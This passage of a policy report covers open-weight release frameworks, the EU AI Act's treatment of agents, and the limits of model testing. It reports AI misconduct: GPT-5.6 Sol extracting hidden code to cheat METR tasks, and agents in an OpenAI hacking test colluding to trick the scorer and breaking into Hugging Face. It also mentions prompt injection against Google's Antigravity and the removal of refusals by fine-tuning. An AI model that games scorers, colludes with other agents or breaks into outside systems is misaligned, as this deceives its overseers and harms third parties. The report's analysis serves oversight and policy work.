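|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, tested as deployed | 45 | 50 | 80 | Green |
| Open, tested after fine-tuning | 60 | 50 | 80 | Yellow |
| Open, tested as released, with lower thresholds | 45 | 35 | 55 | Yellow |
| Open, tested after fine-tuning, with lower thresholds | 60 | 35 | 55 | Red |

In the green zone, a closed-model developer can sell access to the public with ordinary safeguards, but an open-weight developer may publish the weights only if the risk from maliciously fine-tuned copies is also acceptable.

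In the yellow zone, the closed-model developer could still serve many customers, with identity checks, filters and monitoring. The open-weight developer would have to withhold the weights but could offer hosted access or share the model with vetted researchers. In the red zone, both developers would stop. Their options would differ most if they discovered the danger after release, because the open-weight developer could then only warn people and help them prepare.

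Tse and colleagues support both adjustments in the table. They say that developers should assess what fine-tuning could extract and that an open model should cross the threshold at a lower level of "as-released" capability. A developer that does both may count the loss of refusals twice. Lowering the threshold somewhat would still make sense after fine-tuning tests, because the score of 60 does not reflect how many people could use the model or that nobody would be monitoring them. A developer should therefore explain what its lower threshold is meant to cover.

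Tse and colleagues would judge societal resilience for "the receiving society", but published weights reach every society with an internet connection. A model might be tolerable in a country whose hospitals update their software within days but dangerous in one where updates take months. The developer cannot limit published weights to the first country, so a cautious assessment would have to be based on the resilience of the less prepared one.

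### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI had already tried a form of staged release. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company delayed the release of the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It planned to let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widen hosted access, and then release the weights.

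GLM-5.3's cyber capability grew faster than Z.AI expected, and the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting flaws. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains that the two models have the same base and that all of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training, the further training after a model's initial run. There had been some warning, since CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

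Tse and colleagues' rule would cover this change, because they want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change in training data, post-training, architecture, tools or method of release. A rule that required new tests only after a new pretraining run would not have covered it.

Z.AI's restrictions were temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts them with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. After the delay, Z.AI published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them for any purpose.

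Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to pose most of the misuse risk from the largest open models, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing and skill. That may be too reassuring for GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives its base model 700 billion parameters, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts the released model at 320 billion. Even the larger figure, at half a byte per parameter, comes to

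700 × 10^9 × 0.5 bytes = 350 gigabytes.

That fits on one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, which would cost $16 an hour to rent at $2 per chip-hour. Fine-tuning the whole model would take more, but an attacker could afford to run a version that someone else had altered.

### What outsiders found after the release

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 after its release. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on one benchmark, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in showing that open weights are dangerous.

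When an open-source project fixes a security flaw, the corrected code is often public before users receive the update. An attacker who studies the correction may be able to work out the flaw and attack people who are still waiting. *Open-weight models*, published on 29 October by Epoch AI, which does not sell models, reports that GLM-5.3 worked out flaws this way for six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

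A Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that a similar attempt on Chrome failed despite costing around $100,000. After Epoch notified Mozilla, which makes Firefox, Mozilla fixed a flaw that the attacks had relied on.

The ability was not new either. In June, researchers found that Mythos had built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox security fixes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). But Anthropic had first offered Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations so they could prepare their defences. Open weights make a similar ability available to people Anthropic would have turned away. A marginal-risk assessment based only on whether the ability exists somewhere would miss this difference.

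Z.AI had warned about this kind of capability, so Epoch's result does not show that the company tested its model carelessly. The result does suggest that two weeks was too short for defenders to adapt. About two months after the announcement, Firefox fixes were still appearing before the updates that delivered them to users. Epoch recommends shortening the time between fix and update, which would increase what Tse and colleagues call societal resilience. That could also protect users against closed models. A longer delay by Z.AI would have protected them only until another developer published a similar model.

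### Three levels of scrutiny

Tse and colleagues also grade how closely a developer should examine a model before release, according to how it compares with the best closed models:

- Above the closed frontier, a model needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release.
- At the same level, it needs standard evaluations and shared safety guidance.
- Well below, simplified evaluation and self-governance by industry and the open-source community are enough.

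This keeps costs down for developers behind the leaders, but it would exempt GLM-5.3 from the mandatory outside audit, even though the model's own developer thought it dangerous enough to delay. Epoch AI placed the model's cyber capability six to seven months behind the closed frontier. That is below the frontier, though perhaps not "well below", a level Tse and colleagues do not define. The model would be exempt at either level. The levels also rise with the closed frontier, so they share the weakness of other moving baselines.

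A fixed minimum would prevent this. If a fine-tuned version reached a stated level of dangerous capability, the model would need an outside audit, however far ahead the closed models were. Tse and colleagues partly provide for such a minimum elsewhere. They consider worst-case tests necessary for an open-weight release and want developers to review periodically whether small increases in risk have added up. They do not explain how these requirements fit with simplified evaluation for weaker models.

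The top level is also hard to carry out, because continuous monitoring of published weights would have to rely on the indirect methods.

### Z.AI's own example, missing numbers and loss of control

Three of the framework's eight contributors work at Z.AI, and the framework presents the company's GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice. Z.AI's involvement is useful because the company knows what a developer can do before a release deadline, and because outsiders can now compare its next release with a standard it helped to write. But Z.AI is a poor judge of whether its own release was good practice.

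The evidence for the example is thin. Tse and colleagues write that Z.AI published the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete, but their source is the company's own statement of 14 August. The weights were not yet public on that date, so the statement can show what Z.AI planned but not whether the partners finished their work, what they found or whether a bad result would have stopped the release. The example also omits the test results needed to place GLM-5.3 in a zone. An independent report by one of the security partners would have been much more convincing.

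The missing numbers make this harder to check, because Z.AI could put GLM-5.3 in the yellow zone while a competitor put a similar model in the green zone, and both could claim to follow the framework. Caution about fixed numbers is reasonable, since benchmarks go out of date quickly and the right threshold depends on a society's defences. But each developer could still publish its own figures before testing, so that it could not adjust them to suit the result.

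Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. This fits their aim of changing the original framework only where openness changes the risk. They also adopt the original framework's red lines, which still include loss of control.

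The omission is harder to defend in practice, because an open-weight developer cannot stop or fix copies of its model on other people's machines. Openness could therefore make an incident harder to contain even if it did not make one more likely. Evidence may also be slow to appear, for the same reasons that incident reports are slow.

Tse and colleagues also warn in the framework that models with long internal reasoning could form a harmful intention while giving harmless-looking answers, and they want developers to disclose how they monitor that reasoning. Testing for such behaviour before an open release would be a natural next step.

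### Other ways to grade a release

Four other documents propose different ways to set lighter and heavier treatment or to divide responsibilities. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote *Beyond the Binary* (2025) for the Centre for Future Generations, a research group in Brussels. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* is by Thinking Machines, a company that publishes open-weight models and offers Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models on its servers. METR wrote the fill-in template for developers behind the frontier. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which the national standards committee TC260 published on 14 September 2026, has provisions on open-source models.

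| Proposal | What it grades by | Lightest treatment | Strictest treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | Remaining risk, including from altered copies | Publish the weights | Suspend the release |
| Özcan and colleagues | Demonstrated safety | Publish the weights | Possibly no access for most of the world |
| Thinking Machines | Evidence about the model and how well prepared the world is for it | Publish the weights | Hosted access for selected users |
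| METR | Benchmark scores and specialist training data | Cheap tests and regular contact with an auditor | Intensive tests and a halt if protections fall behind |

Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, they suggest letting only credentialed researchers download it, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with sensitive data. Other researchers could work in a "sandbox", a controlled environment where they could use the model but not copy its weights. They want government AI safety institutes to lead on thresholds and test methods, so release decisions would depend less on the developer's judgement than under Tse and colleagues' framework. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* bases the decision on current conditions as well as capability, which is close to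 the idea of societal resilience.

Thinking Machines has the most detailed plan for the steps between closed and open release. Defenders get early hosted access to find and fix weaknesses. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model, and vetted safety researchers can study its internals. The public gets monitored access before anyone can download the weights. A model moves forward only if the evidence supports it, and the company does not treat the sequence as fixed.

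The company has also described how it assessed its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran internal tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. Apollo Research, one of the outside testers, looked for scheming and sabotage, so this open-weight developer did consider loss of control worth testing. The fine-tuned versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks compared with existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

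The Inkling models were not at the frontier, so the comparison was fairly easy to pass. Thinking Machines calls its proposal a high-level framework, not a complete release standard. It has yet to decide what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next or what would stop a release. These are also the main decisions that Tse and colleagues leave open for a model in the yellow zone. If such a model is safe only because its developer controls access, the developer can safely publish it later only if defenders have caught up or new tests show that the danger is smaller than the developer feared.

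METR's template is easier to apply because it grades by test scores. It leaves the thresholds blank but supplies reference scores, such as 79% for human experts and 57.4% for GPT-4o on a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures.

The template makes no separate provision for open weights, however. In the heavy tier, testers must try as hard as an attacker who had the full weights, including by fine-tuning, so the test suits an open release. But the developer may then rely on refusals or filters to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons, and neither would reliably protect a downloaded copy. In the light tier, cheap benchmarks may be enough for a weak model, because it has few dangerous abilities for an attacker to uncover. An open-weight developer could use METR's tiers to decide how much to test, then Tse and colleagues' framework to decide how to release the model.

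As Tse and colleagues describe them, the Chinese provisions divide responsibilities but do not grade how open a release should be. (Their text calls the document version 2.0, but they cite version 3.0.) TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to write shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. This would help a firm that fine-tunes an open model and does not know which safety work it is now responsible for. It would do less to stop misuse. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models despite a ban in the licence. The MIT licence that Z.AI chose for GLM-5.3 contains no such ban, so any prohibited uses would have to appear elsewhere, for example as advice in the model card.

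### What gated access gives up

One objection to all the forms of restricted access is that they remove much of what makes open weights useful. Three examples come from Tse and colleagues' own list of benefits. A hospital may need to run a model on its own premises because patient records cannot leave the building. Researchers may want to adapt a model to a language that large developers neglect. Defenders may need a model that no provider can switch off during an attack, and hosted access cannot meet their need or the hospital's.

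Vetting also changes who benefits. A well-known university or a large security company can easily prove its credentials, while an independent researcher in a poor country may have no institution to vouch for them. Open release is supposed to spread the power to develop and examine AI beyond a few companies, but those companies keep much of that power if they decide who qualifies for access.

Thinking Machines argues that hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor use and revoke access. This is plausible for the researchers adapting a model to a neglected language, but less so for anyone who needs privacy or long-term independence from the provider. The company also has a commercial reason to prefer this arrangement. Özcan and colleagues concede that sandboxes and verified downloads fall short of full openness. They also accept that some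 future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, and think that withholding them from most of the world may be the safest course.

The objection is much stronger against permanent restrictions than against a delay. A two-week delay like Z.AI's does little harm to legitimate users, and even a few months would be reasonable if defenders used the time to fix serious flaws. A permanent restriction would need evidence of severe harm that defenders could not prevent, and the developer should have to justify it again as defences improve.

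Verified downloads give each approved user a complete copy of the weights, and a single leak would make them permanently public. Hosted access avoids this risk, so it is safer while a model remains in the yellow zone, though it gives researchers less freedom.

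## The EU AI Act without a category for agents

The EU's AI Act has rules for AI models and for AI systems, the finished products built on them, but none specifically for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model. It usually also has an interface, which makes it an AI system, so the rules for both models and systems apply. The Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient, but calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

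A separate category for agents would be hard to define. The Commission notes that people use the word "agent" for different kinds of products and that the boundary between agents and other AI is still changing. A company could probably avoid a narrow legal definition with a small design change, such as asking the user to confirm each step.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition of an AI system may not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The Act defines an AI system by its outputs, "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". This list is open-ended, and an agent acts by generating commands that other software carries out, so most agents probably fit the definition. It is harder to determine which duties they then have.

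### Two sets of duties for one agent

Suppose a software company sells an office agent that reads email, searches files and books meetings, and the agent runs on another developer's model. That developer has the duties of a model provider, which are heaviest for systemic-risk models. The software company is the system's provider, and a firm that uses the agent in its work is a "deployer".

Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Others are high-risk because their intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. How powerful an agent's underlying model is does not determine whether the agent is high-risk.

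### Screening job applicants

Suppose a logistics firm buys the office agent and tells it to screen 300 job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which came out on 19 May and are not binding, give similar examples.

| Task | Treatment in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Arranging interviews around people's calendars | Exempt |
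| Putting CVs into a searchable database | Exempt |
| Checking a professional qualification against an official register | Exempt |
| Searching professional websites and drawing up a shortlist | High-risk |
| Scoring or ranking applicants | High-risk |
| Giving applicants a risk score after a background check | High-risk |
| Helping an applicant tailor their own CV to a job | Not a recruitment use, because the applicant controls it |

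The exemptions are for systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory work, improve something a person has already finished, or look for patterns in past decisions. They never cover profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their job performance. Ranking applicants will usually be profiling. Leaving the final choice to a recruiter doesn't change the classification, because the ranking only has to influence that choice appreciably.

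An agent may do several of these tasks in one run. The Commission would judge linked components together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, so arranging interviews would lose its exemption if the same agent also ranked the applicants. This would stop a vendor from avoiding the rules by splitting a hiring tool into harmless-looking parts.

Another paragraph of the draft is broader and, read literally, denies the exemption to any component of an agentic system, whatever the system's purpose. An agent that only booked interviews would then be high-risk. The breadth is probably a drafting error, because the paragraph cites a passage on a different subject.

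### Who becomes the provider

The software company's description of its product largely determines whether it or the logistics firm is responsible for the screening agent. If the software company advertises the agent for any office task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the agent as high-risk from the start. The software company would then have to meet the high-risk requirements before selling the agent, and the logistics firm would be only a deployer.

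If the software company excludes hiring in its advertisements and instructions as well as its terms of service, the agent is not high-risk when sold. The logistics firm then changes the agent's purpose by using it for hiring, and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. A disclaimer alone would not protect the software company if its sales videos showed the agent ranking CVs.

DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its purpose and may therefore take on a provider's duties. This view fits cases where the vendor has excluded hiring better than cases where it has not, because the Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its own materials.

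The logistics firm did not build the agent, so it would need help from the software company. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a recent amendment normally requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. But these duties do not apply if the provider has "clearly specified" that customers should not turn the system into a high-risk one. A software company that excludes hiring clearly enough to avoid the high-risk rules will usually meet this condition too. The logistics firm would then have a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

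There is a good argument that a firm should take responsibility when it uses a product for something its maker has ruled out, and the sensible course is to buy a tool designed for recruitment. However, an employee who doesn't know the rule exists could make the firm a provider by typing a single instruction. It is unclear from the draft whether one instruction is enough to change a system's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these responsibilities, and they will need to clarify this.

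### What a conformity assessment would examine

Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use, its provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, in a "conformity assessment". Providers of recruitment systems do this themselves, without an outside body. They check their quality management and technical documentation, including how they manage risks, select data, keep logs and provide for human oversight. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure.

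Accuracy is hard to measure for the screening agent because two good recruiters may choose different shortlists. The provider could compare the agent's ranking with past hiring decisions, but that would reward the agent for repeating any bias in them. Robustness is easier to test, for example by changing the order or layout of the CVs and checking whether the ranking stays the same.

A security test should include CVs with hidden instructions to rank the applicant first. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which instructions hidden in a website made Google's Antigravity agent steal login details and code. The provider should also check what the recruiter sees, because someone who reviews only the agent's top ten cannot notice a strong applicant among the other 290.

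A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. For now, the provider of a screening agent has to choose its own tests and decide what result is good enough.

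### Autonomy and tool use in the model rules

Under the Act, a model's abilities as an agent can affect how it is classified. Annex XIII lists what the Commission takes into account when it designates a model as systemic-risk, and point (e) includes the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. A model below the compute threshold could therefore be designated because it works well as an agent. Point (e) does not itself require a developer to test or limit those abilities.

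The Code of Practice contains the practical requirements. Its appendix on sources of risk lists a model's ability to act autonomously, plan far ahead and learn new tasks. It also covers how the model is used, including its access to tools, the level of human oversight and its interactions with other AI systems. Providers must consider these when they identify systemic risks.

The Code requires tests with tools and scaffolds. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that, for these tests, a provider might have an agent manage customer requests over a long period and check whether it starts taking unintended actions as conditions change.

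The Code also suggests safeguards for groups of interacting agents, such as ways to identify the agents and monitor incidents. These are examples, so a provider may choose other measures. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Code's safeguards work better against a single harmful request than against an agent that gradually adopts a bad strategy, through steps that a filter may not flag individually.

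These rules would do little to protect the rejected job applicants. They cover large-scale harms, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. They also apply to the model's developer, which may not know that the logistics firm is using its model for hiring. The firm that knows the most about an agent's tools and permissions is often the furthest removed from the model's development.

### What guidance can fix

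Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes that a system's boundaries are clear when it goes on sale, its risks stay fairly stable and each company's role is distinct. They find these assumptions weak for agents. The Commission holds that general definitions can cover new technology and that it can develop its approach as agents change. How well this answers their criticism depends on whether the problem lies in how the Act is interpreted or in its wording.

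Gardhouse and colleagues object to classification partly because it was unclear whether a provider could avoid the high-risk rules simply by describing its agent's purpose narrowly. They accept that the draft guidelines bring "much-needed clarity", and the Commission deserves some credit for providing it without a new category.

But the provider still makes the first assessment of whether its system is high-risk. If it claims an exemption for a listed use, it must document its reasons and register the system, and authorities can correct and penalise a false claim. If it instead says the agent has no high-risk purpose, it registers nothing, and an authority may learn of the agent only after someone complains.

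An agent's purpose is harder for guidance to fix in advance. Providers assess intended use before a product goes on sale, but a general agent's task may not exist until a customer describes it. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* advises teams to review the classification whenever they change an agent's purpose, data access, tools or affected users. This advice is useful for a firm with a compliance department. For other firms, the vendor could make the agent refuse excluded tasks or warn the user, which would work better than a limit in the terms of service.

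Gardhouse and colleagues also object that the performance requirements are vague or poorly suited to agents. Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices but lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters and gave away a PlayStation 5. The experiments were informal, but they suggest that an agent's performance in one office doesn't reliably predict its performance in another.

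The Act's robustness requirement focuses on technical faults and gives backups and fail-safe plans as examples of remedies. It is harder to apply to an agent that works without a fault but pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted. The duty to manage risks throughout a system's life could cover some of these failures, but only if the provider can reasonably reduce them through design or technical information. Detailed standards could make both duties more useful for agents, so the Commission's answer is plausible, but the missed deadlines are a reason to doubt that the standards will keep up.

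Model developers must also give firms that build on their models a "good understanding" of what the models can and cannot do. Gardhouse and colleagues find this requirement underspecified and think those firms have few ways to demand more information. The AI Office has since opened a channel for these firms to report a model developer's infringements, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The channel does not settle how much information the firms should receive.

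Deployers choose an agent's tools, permissions and environment, yet their main duties under the Act concerning its performance are to monitor it and keep logs. Gardhouse and colleagues find this concerning. Only an amendment could change it, because guidance cannot add duties that the Act leaves out.

The list of sensitive uses causes a similar problem. The retailer's refund agent from the Illinois example could empty an account, but issuing refunds is not on the list, so the high-risk rules would not apply. The Commission can add uses without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas. A rule based on what an agent has permission to do, such as spending money above a certain amount, would cover the refund agent without requiring a definition of "agent".

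### What applies before December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them without changing the core requirements, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The rules for the listed uses, including recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The lack of standards was one reason for the delay.

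Until then, the logistics firm can use its screening agent without a conformity assessment under the Act. EU data-protection and equality law still apply, and equality law protects people even before they formally apply for a job. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people already apply to agents. Its ban on inferring emotions at work would cover an agent that judged employees' moods from video calls, unless it did so for medical or safety reasons.

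Since 2 August 2026, systems that deal directly with people must also disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* (2026) lists exceptions for internal assistants used by trained staff and for tools that help a human representative who gives the final answer. An agent that interviews applicants would have to identify itself, but one that ranks their CVs and reports only to a recruiter probably would not. The ranking agent may affect applicants more, and they might never learn that it was involved.

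The AI Office enforces the transparency rules and the bans for agents whose provider also developed the underlying model, while national authorities enforce them for most others. A model developer's own office agent and a start-up's agent built on the same model could therefore have different supervisors. The AI Office has invited bids for technical work on AI safety. One part of that work is evaluating agents, which could give supervisors some common tests.

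The Act exempts most systems already on the market by a cut-off date from the high-risk rules, unless their design later changes significantly. The draft guidelines, published before the Omnibus took effect, give that date as 2 August 2026. A vendor that replaces its agent's model every few months would struggle to argue that the design has stayed the same.

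## What a test of a model says about an agent

Measurements from 2026 suggest that a firm building an agent can't use test results for the underlying model in place of most of its own testing. The firm usually has those results because the model's developer publishes them.

### The same model with two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a best score of 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

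| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. This difference mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

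OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores and in selling the interface that produced them, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support its finding.

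ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score because the standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with its provider's own features. Comparing a score of one kind with a score of the other is misleading. According to TNW, a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW had also published the comparison.

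A benchmark score is a poor threshold for a rule because it depends on the scaffold used in the test. If a rule placed models above 80% in a stricter tier, Astra could fall in either tier depending on the scaffold, and a developer that wanted lighter duties could test with the plainer scaffold. The rule would have to name a scaffold or, like the EU's Code of Practice, require testing with the scaffolds that the developer expects users to add, which an open-weight developer will find hard to predict.

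The puzzles have fixed rules and clear goals, so the size of the effect may differ for an agent that answers customers' emails, but the general point is likely to hold. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that prompt formats, settings and the surrounding software are part of what an agent test measures. They add that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness rather than a lack of ability.

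### Three scores for a model that cheats

How testers score an agent's work can matter as much as the scaffold. METR measures models by their "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take, so the time horizon does not show how long the agent can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes.

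METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
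|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The first method, METR's standard one, treats a model that cheated as unable to do the task honestly, which may be wrong. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval became very wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

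METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats. A firm that gives the same model different instructions may therefore see more or less cheating than METR did.

If a firm uses a model to repair software and the agent makes a failing check pass without fixing the fault, that cheating is an important result for the firm. A time horizon has to count the attempt as a success, a failure or missing data, and none of these would show the firm that the agent cheated. The firm would learn more from a count of how often the agent cheated and how often it admitted doing so.

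METR's tests mainly measured capability. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it said it had not tried to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. It also had not checked compliance with the thresholds in Anthropic's policy. A firm could not use these tests as evidence that its agent will follow instructions.

### Small errors over many steps

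An agent may take hundreds of steps in one task, so an error rate that looks tiny in a test of single answers can become large. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a serious error at each step. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 = 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

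An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right would make a serious error in about 63% of its 1,000-step tasks and just under 10% of its 100-step tasks.

Errors are often not independent. An agent that misreads a customer's request at the start may make ten wrong decisions because of it. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, an agent makes an average of one error per 1,000-step task. If errors always came in groups of ten, only about one task in ten would contain any, but that task would go badly wrong. An agent may also notice and correct a mistake, which reduces the chance of lasting harm.

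Errors can also concentrate in the hardest tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began during a hacking test with 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed while helping one another cheat. A tester who used only solvable tasks would have seen much less misconduct, and an average over all 898 would not have shown which tasks it came from.

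Even repeated tests can leave it unclear whether a model fails occasionally on every task or always on the same ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model would answer correctly about 91% of the time, since 0.91^5 is roughly 0.625. But it might instead always get the same 62.5% right and always fail the rest. A firm could manage that pattern more easily, because it could learn which jobs not to give the model.

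Showing that an agent has a low error rate also takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1% per step, a tester needs about 3,000 independent steps without a serious error. Reducing the risk for a 1,000-step task to 1% requires a rate of about 0.001% per step, which takes about 300,000 steps to show, and someone has to check each step for errors. A large developer could afford this for a few standard agents, but a start-up probably could not repeat it every time it changed a tool.

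### Harm before any release

In the July incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The agents obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

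Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately helped one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026)). The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI says most of them already had the answer they needed and gained no points from the attack.

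The investigation covered only 7–13 July, a limit OpenAI set, and did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. The investigators had six days and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, although agents running on that model accounted for about 5% of the activity. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

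Testing one agent at a time would probably have missed this behaviour. According to OpenAI, the agents gained abilities well beyond those of any single agent by pooling their work. Some also dropped their own tasks and worked for the group. A company that runs many copies of one agent would therefore need to test them together, even if it intends them to work alone.

The incident also exposes a weakness in rules that apply only once a model is released. California's transparency report and the White House tests both depend on a release, so neither would have applied to a model that OpenAI meant to keep internal. The EU AI Act covers models that a provider puts on the market, so it may not cover an internal research model either. California requires large developers to assess risks from internal use, but it is unclear whether testing a model counts as use. Platformer notes that OpenAI was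 not required to publish so much detail, a gap that California's proposed incident definition would only partly close.

Rules that apply only at release may miss the most capable agents for months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi's commentary on METR's November study of Anthropic, quotes an analyst who says AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. One remedy is to start some duties at training or at the first risky test. The American state laws already make a company a frontier developer when it begins to train a large enough model, so they could impose a duty then without a new definition.

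Rules that require more testing can also create risk. OpenAI ran its hacking tests with fewer safeguards than its products have, to measure what the models could do. A tampering test of an open-weight model goes further by removing the model's refusals. Small developers and outside testers may have weaker security than OpenAI, so a rule that requires them to run such tests should also set safety conditions, or give them access to a government or university facility that meets those conditions.

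Other laboratories have had incidents during tests. MacCarthy describes three:

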